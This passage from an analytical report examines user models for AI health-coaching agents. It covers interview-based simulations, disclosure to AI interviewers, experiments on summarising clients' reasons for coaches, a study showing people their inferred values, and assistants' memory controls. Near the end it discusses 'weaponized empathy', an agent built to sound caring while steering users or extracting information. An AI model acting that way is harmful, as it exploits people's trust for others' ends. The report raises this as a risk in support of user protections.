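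The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole gap, though. On survey questions with ordered answers, the interview's correlation across people was 0.57, far above Peng's average of 0.197. Some of that difference may arise because the 0.57 estimates the link between the opinions behind people's answers, which is usually higher than an ordinary correlation, and because Opus 5.5 is a newer model than the one Peng's twins used. But subject matter is a likelier reason for most of it. The American Voices script and the General Social Survey both cover politics, religion, work and family, while personality questionnaires have little to do with luxury goods. Park's games, which the interview didn't cover, produced correlations as low as Peng's.

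Neither study therefore supports the idea that a long enough interview lets a model predict a person's answers on every topic. Park and colleagues write that an interview about fashion would not be worth the expense if the task concerned exercise and fitness.

### Whether people are frank with an AI

All of this assumes that people told the interviewer the truth, but people are often not fully honest with human interviewers. In 2024, researchers ran Britain's Skills and Employment Survey both face to face and online. According to a column in The Irish Times, 14 per cent of people said in person that they were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23 per cent online. Some of the difference may come from who agreed to answer online, but the researchers also found signs that people describe things more positively to a human interviewer.

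However, an online form has no interviewer, and an AI that talks and asks follow-up questions may feel more like a person. The same column from November 2026 reports what happened when Nesta, a British innovation agency, used AI interviewers. People who distrusted AI gave short answers, while others found it easier to share their experiences without looking another human in the eye. People who could use their own language instead of English said far more than they had face to face.

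Nesta's published accounts offer weaker evidence than these remarks suggest. *Can AI drive innovation in qualitative research?* describes almost 200 AI interviews, averaging about 15 minutes each. Some participants felt less judged, but many answers were only a few words long, and one interview by a person could yield as many insights as dozens by the AI. Some people treated the questions as a test and looked up the answers. In Nesta's *Testing AI-powered interviewers with vulnerable groups*, five parents generally considered an AI interviewer safe and non-judgemental, but they only discussed how they would feel about questions on stress or childbirth and didn't have to answer them. Neither project compared what people told an AI with what they told a person, or with the truth.

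Controlled experiments disagree on whether people disclose more when they believe they are talking to a machine or to a person. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas’s Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* summarises a 2014 study in which people talked about themselves to an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed that a person was operating it and others that it was fully automatic. Those who thought it was automatic were less afraid of disclosing things and tried less to make a good impression, and observers found them more open. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults disclosed more to a chatbot when they thought it was human. With so few participants, the newer result may not hold up. The two results could also both be right, because embarrassing facts are easier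 to admit to a machine that can't look down on people, but people have less reason to confide in something that can't care about them.

Getting people to say more is easier than getting them to be frank. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, from Ohio State University, describes an experiment with 2,243 American adults in which a chatbot that asked up to three follow-up questions about immigration and tariffs obtained more information than an ordinary survey. If the questions also shape opinions, as the title suggests they may, participants may have formed some of their views while answering, which would be consistent with research on constructed preferences.

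Park and colleagues told participants that the interviewer was an AI. At least some were very open with it. One described a childhood head injury and years of untreated depression in answer to the opening question. But the accuracy of the predictions doesn't show how frank people were in general. If someone exaggerates how often he votes in both the interview and the survey, the model will predict the exaggerated answer and be marked correct.

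John may also be less open with a coach than Park's participants were with researchers they would never meet, because the coach will remember what he says and act on it. He may be less willing to admit that he drinks if the coach will then bring it up every Friday, or if his employer pays for the coaching.

### Predicting John's answers and helping him

Suppose a model has read a two-hour interview with John and correctly predicts that he will call exercise very important and report doing it once a week. The agent coaching him still has to decide whether to remind him on a rainy evening, suggest the pool or leave him alone. It could use the model to predict whether John would agree to a reminder, but even a correct prediction would only cover what he would say that evening. At the end of the year, he might wish the agent had pushed him harder, or less. *Identity from the Outside* describes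 Park's results as the strongest evidence of their kind, but notes that they measure matching answers to questionnaires and tasks, without following people over time or asking those who know them well.

The retest may be more useful to a designer than the predictions. Participants repeated about 80 per cent of their survey answers after two weeks. A subgroup of 200 chose the same option on only 58 per cent of the personality questions and made the same choice in 53 per cent of the games. An agent that asks John a question once and stores the answer permanently will often store an answer he would change two weeks later. It could repeat a few important questions after some weeks and check with him before acting on any answers that changed.

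A simulation of John would not show this uncertainty. The interview-based simulations gave the same survey answers 96 per cent of the time when the researchers ran them twice. An agent that consulted the simulation instead of asking John would get more consistent answers than John could give, and would keep getting the same answers after he had changed his mind.

Park's interviews could support a more relevant test. A model could write a week's health advice for each participant from their own transcript, and a second version from the transcript of another participant of the same age, sex and politics. Participants would choose between the two without knowing which was which, and choose again after trying the advice for a few weeks. If they chose the version based on their own transcript no more often than the other, a coach would have little reason to interview its users for two hours, even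 if the interviews accurately predicted their views on banks and the death penalty.

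## Showing the user model to clinicians, coaches and the users themselves

What John tells his agent could also help the people who treat him. A doctor who sees him for 15 minutes every few months is unlikely to learn that he skips his evening walk whenever a meeting runs late, but an agent that talks to him every week may well have a record of it. Whether this helps the doctor depends on how the agent presents it. John also needs to see what the agent has recorded, because he is the best judge of whether it is right and whether he wants the doctor to have it.

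### What healthcare experts wanted from a report

Chen's dissertation describes a focus group in which five experts discussed such an agent for people with type 2 diabetes. Four were senior scientists in personalised health, two of whom also worked part-time as healthcare professionals. The fifth was a researcher who applied machine learning to health data.

They discussed a storyboard about a patient who plans to exercise three times a week but records no exercise for five days. The agent asks why, and he explains that his family was visiting. A few weeks later, the agent finds his grandson's birthday in his calendar and suggests that he discuss the birthday with the doctor's assistant. The agent also tells the assistant how important his family is to him, so that she can plan his food and medication around the party.

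According to the experts, general practitioners see these patients three or four times a year for about 15 minutes. Doctors rarely ask about values because they lack the time and training, and patients may not be ready to discuss them. They often prescribe medication because they can't deal with all the obstacles to a healthier life in one appointment. The experts thought an agent could learn about these obstacles between appointments, save patients from repeating themselves, and make sensitive subjects easier to raise.

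They were most interested in the summary the agent would write for the doctor, which they wanted to be short and suited to the reader's profession. A general practitioner would mainly need information that affects medical decisions, such as how well a drug is working or why a patient isn't following advice. This is sensible, but the doctor might then never see the values that alignment dialogues are meant to uncover.

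The experts were sceptical about letting the agent suggest treatments, partly because medical problems are complex. They also worried about which information it would pass on. They said patients should know why the agent collects this information, how their carers will use it, and what they gain from sharing it. Professionals have no standard way of holding these conversations, so designers have no script to copy. A rigid script might also keep patients from saying what matters.

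Five people gave these opinions about an imaginary agent, and none of them took part as a patient. The dissertation's abstract overstates the evidence by suggesting that such agents facilitate early diagnoses, which the experts only hoped for. A patient might also have asked why the storyboard has no scene in which its patient approves the message to the assistant. The patient in the storyboard missed some exercise because he had guests, and the agent turned this into a statement about his values, but he may have wanted to go for a walk and stayed at home out of politeness.

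### A conversation, a list or a diagram

Chen then tested how an agent should present a client's reasons to a coach. In an online experiment, 94 people, mostly without professional coaching experience, read about eight fictional clients who had not kept to a health goal. One group read each client's full conversation with an agent. Another read a list of the client's statements, sorted under headings such as "work-related constraints". The third group could read the same sentences by clicking on icons in a circular diagram.

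After each client, participants answered two multiple-choice questions with three options each, one about the client's main reasons and one about what the client would probably do in a similar situation. The conversations came in versions of about 125 and 250 words, and the table shows results averaged over both lengths.

| | Conversation | List | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the reasons | 97% | 93% | 91% |
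| Predicted what the client would do | 54% | 56% | 54% |
| Time to identify the reasons correctly | 59 seconds | 40 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Would help me advise people (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Overall usefulness, rated at the end (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

Participants who read the list took about a third less time than those who read the conversation, but made a few more mistakes. The diagram also led to more mistakes than the conversation and was not significantly faster, but participants rated it the most useful. When asked which they would rather have as a coach, 61 per cent of the diagram group chose the diagram over the conversation, while 38 per cent of the list group chose the list. Since the list and the diagram contained the same sentences, the layout alone seems to have made the summary feel more complete. A favourable rating is weak evidence that a summary works, as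 with the recaps in the chatbot experiment.

The predictions matter more to a coach, who has to suggest something for next week. Participants got only a little over half of them right, where guessing would have got a third right, and no format improved their accuracy. Chen concludes that longer conversations help, because accuracy was 59 to 62 per cent with the long versions and 46 to 49 per cent with the short ones. But the table of response times lists 223 correct predictions for the short versions and 176 for the long ones, which implies the opposite. One of the tables probably has its labels reversed, so the experiment doesn't show how much detail a coach needs.

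People who said they knew a lot about healthy living were worse at identifying the reasons, yet they rated the formats as more useful. Chen suggests they may have relied on what they already knew and read less carefully. If so, professional coaches might do the same, and an experiment with lay people can't rule that out.

The experiment also assumed that clients told the truth in the conversations, which the researchers had written. The researchers marked an answer as correct if it agreed with the text. One client, for example, comes home late, feels too exhausted to exercise and watches television, and the correct prediction is that the client will do so again. A real client might blame exhaustion because admitting to a fear of the gym is more embarrassing. All three formats would convey this excuse equally well, so the experiment tested whether answers matched what clients said, not whether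 what they said was true.

A summary can also add something the client didn't say. The list puts watching television under "Preference & Prioritization", although the client explains it as the easiest way to switch off after a long day. A coach who skims the headings might conclude that the client prefers television to exercise. An agent could link each entry to the client's own words to reduce this risk and give readers the context that many of them missed, but only the client can say whether an entry is true.

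### Showing people the values inferred from their chats

*AI and My Values* reports a study in which 20 people inspected a model of their own values. The researchers recruited the participants, all in their twenties, through personal and professional contacts. Participants chatted for an average of 24 days with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4 to act like a curious friend. Its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent it about 160 messages each and spent 3.3 hours chatting, although the study required only 40 minutes.

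Each participant also filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and a language model filled it in for them based on their chats. In a long interview, participants explored a map of the topics they had talked about, where they could click on a topic to see the messages behind it and the model's reasoning. They then compared a chart of their values based on their own answers with one based on the model's, without knowing which was which. Afterwards, they could read the model's explanation for each of its 57 answers.

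The model's answer matched the participant's 30 per cent of the time and was within one point 64 per cent of the time. This is only a moderate success, because a random guess on a six-point scale is within one point up to half the time. Fifteen participants preferred the chart based on their own answers. The five who preferred the model's chart included one who had misread some of the questions and one who thought Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of a scale.

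Participants found some of the model's inferences impressive and disputed others. Here are four of the disagreements:

| Value | Own answer | Model's answer | Model's evidence | Participant's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being wealthy | 5 | 2 | Had mentioned a cheap but good kebab | The connection was forced |
| Avoiding shame | 3 | 6 | Had described feeling embarrassed to exist | Doesn't care what others think |
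| Having power over people | 2 | 5 | Liked to provoke reactions from the chatbot | Sounded like him, but overstated |
| Living in a secure country | 5 | 2 | Had never mentioned it | Agreed with the model |

In the last and most worrying case, the model treated the man's silence about national security as indifference, though people rarely discuss that subject with a chatty friend. When he read the explanation, he decided that it was "really true" and that he just didn't think about the subject. The researchers see this as automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, but he might also have learned something about himself. As with the values cards, we can't tell from his change of mind which it was.

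At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and seven of the 20 agreed that it can have them. The 13 include anyone who already thought so before the study. The researchers also warn that people can be persuaded by an explanation whether or not it is accurate. They could measure this by changing some of the model's scores at random, having it write equally fluent explanations for the false scores, and counting how many of those explanations people accept.

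The researchers recommend what they call friction to make people less easily persuaded. An agent could ask users for their own view first, then show them reasons for and against its inference, how uncertain it is, and the messages it relied on. Asking first seems especially useful, because the record would then show whether the explanation had changed the user's mind. A confidence score is a weaker safeguard. The model gave its answer about shame 95 per cent confidence, but the participant rejected it.

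### What assistants let users see, correct and delete

Most people will first see a stored model of themselves in the memory of a general assistant. Exame's *ChatGPT, Gemini e Claude agora lembram de você* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offered memory controls at the end of November 2026. Their designs are rather different, according to the companies' help pages (OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). Gemini also has a newer memory summary, which OKDiario's *Qué sabe de ti tu asistente de IA* describes, drawing on Google's help pages.

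| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can see | A summary that may omit details; some can switch to an older list of saved items | Everything in memory, as a list of topics | What they asked it to save; paying US users can also see a summary, in English only |
| How they can correct it | Edit the summary or say so in a chat | Edit the topic or say so in a chat | Edit the saved item, or the summary if they have it |
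| What can remain after they delete a chat | Separate memories saved from it | Memories created from it | The same information in a connected app, such as Gmail |

Claude's list is the easiest of these to check because users can read and change each topic. ChatGPT's summary is easier to skim but less complete. OpenAI switched to it because saved items went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that now draws on many chats and can put "You're going to Singapore in July" into the past tense after the trip. Users have less to maintain, but they can't see everything that might affect a reply. ChatGPT may list the sources it used below a reply, though OpenAI warns that this list can also be incomplete.

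Asking the assistant what it remembers doesn't solve this problem. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) found that ChatGPT's answer did not fully match its list of saved memories. That was before the redesign, but a generated answer is still another summary.

Deleting a detail completely takes several steps. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant less likely to bring a subject up, but leaves the source in place. To remove a detail from ChatGPT, users have to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, and every chat, file and connected app that contains it. For information from a connected app, Google tells users to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app, because Gemini might otherwise find it again.

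The companies also treat sensitive subjects differently. Claude doesn't save information about subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns this on, and it then shows a notice each time it saves something. It never saves some details, such as criminal history or immigration status, even on request. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless users ask it to, but warns on its memory page that sensitive information they share can still appear there. A health coach needs health details. If John used Claude as his coach, he would have to opt in before it could remember his blood pressure.

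### Remembered facts and a model of values

These memories mostly contain facts and preferences. In *Dreaming*, OpenAI judges memory by whether ChatGPT uses earlier information, follows preferences and constraints, and keeps up with the passage of time. ChatGPT can do this without storing the reason for a preference. If its memory records only that a user is vegetarian, it can avoid suggesting steak, but it can't determine whether to suggest a buttery pasta. That dish would suit someone who objects to killing animals better than someone who is worried about cholesterol.

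Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* repeats an example from Google. An assistant infers from hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course that he loves golf, but he goes there for his son. He can correct this by saying he doesn't like golf, which removes the false preference but doesn't record why he goes. The assistant might then stop suggesting golf holidays and also stop telling him about junior tournaments his son would enjoy. A semantic user model could store the missing relation, that going to the golf course lets him spend time with his son.

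A value is harder to check than a fact. A user can easily say whether he has a son, but his answer to whether he puts family before his career may change from week to week. A value is also harder to delete, because the assistant may have inferred it from dozens of remarks and could infer it again if he deletes the conclusion but keeps the chats. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may create new memories from old chats if users turn memory off and later back on.

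Accurate information can also do harm if an assistant uses it in the wrong place. The same Hindustan Times article describes Brian Del Rosario, who told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. When he later complained about a frustrating day at work, the chatbot attributed his frustration to the divorce. He needed to limit the entry to travel plans, because it was true and there was nothing to correct.

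### Consent and misuse

A record of what John values can also be used to persuade him. It might show that he gives in to suggestions when he is tired, feels guilty about his weight, and spends more when a purchase is for his grandchildren. A coach could use this information to avoid upsetting him, but a company could use it to sell him supplements. *AI and My Values* calls the second use "weaponized empathy", in which an agent sounds caring but is designed to steer people or extract information from them.

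Letting John correct the record doesn't protect him from this, because each correction makes the record more accurate and so more useful to anyone who wants to exploit it. The study's participants seem to have distinguished seeing such a record from controlling its use. Seventy per cent did not feel uneasy about an AI analysing their conversations, but 85 per cent were concerned about companies creating profiles of people's values. The researchers want users to be able to see what an agent infers, limit it and withdraw it.

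Other people may already have access to what users tell an assistant. According to Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*, the policies of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic allow staff to review some conversations, and Google can keep reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them. Employers may have access too. Anthropic says that the owner of a company account can't view an employee's individual memories, but it says on the same page that administrators can export them. An employee who told such an assistant about a drinking problem might reasonably have concluded from the first statement that their employer couldn't see it.

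A single agreement at the start can't cover all these uses. John may want both his coach and his doctor to know that he skips walks because his knee hurts. He may also want his coach to know that he avoids the gym because he is ashamed of his body, but not want this in his medical file. The agent could show him each report before sending it and let him remove or reword entries. He would need to know who would read it and what they would use it for, as the experts in the focus group recommended. He should also be able to refuse without losing the coaching, since otherwise his agreement would mean little.

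People John talks about have no such choice. *AI and My Values* reports that one participant discussed her mother's politics and another described his roommate's habits. If John complains that his wife dislikes his diet, the agent may build a profile of her too, which she can't correct and probably doesn't know about. The agent could avoid much of this by storing only what it needs to support him. To plan a walk, for example, it can store that John eats dinner with his family at seven and leave out what it has inferred about his marriage.
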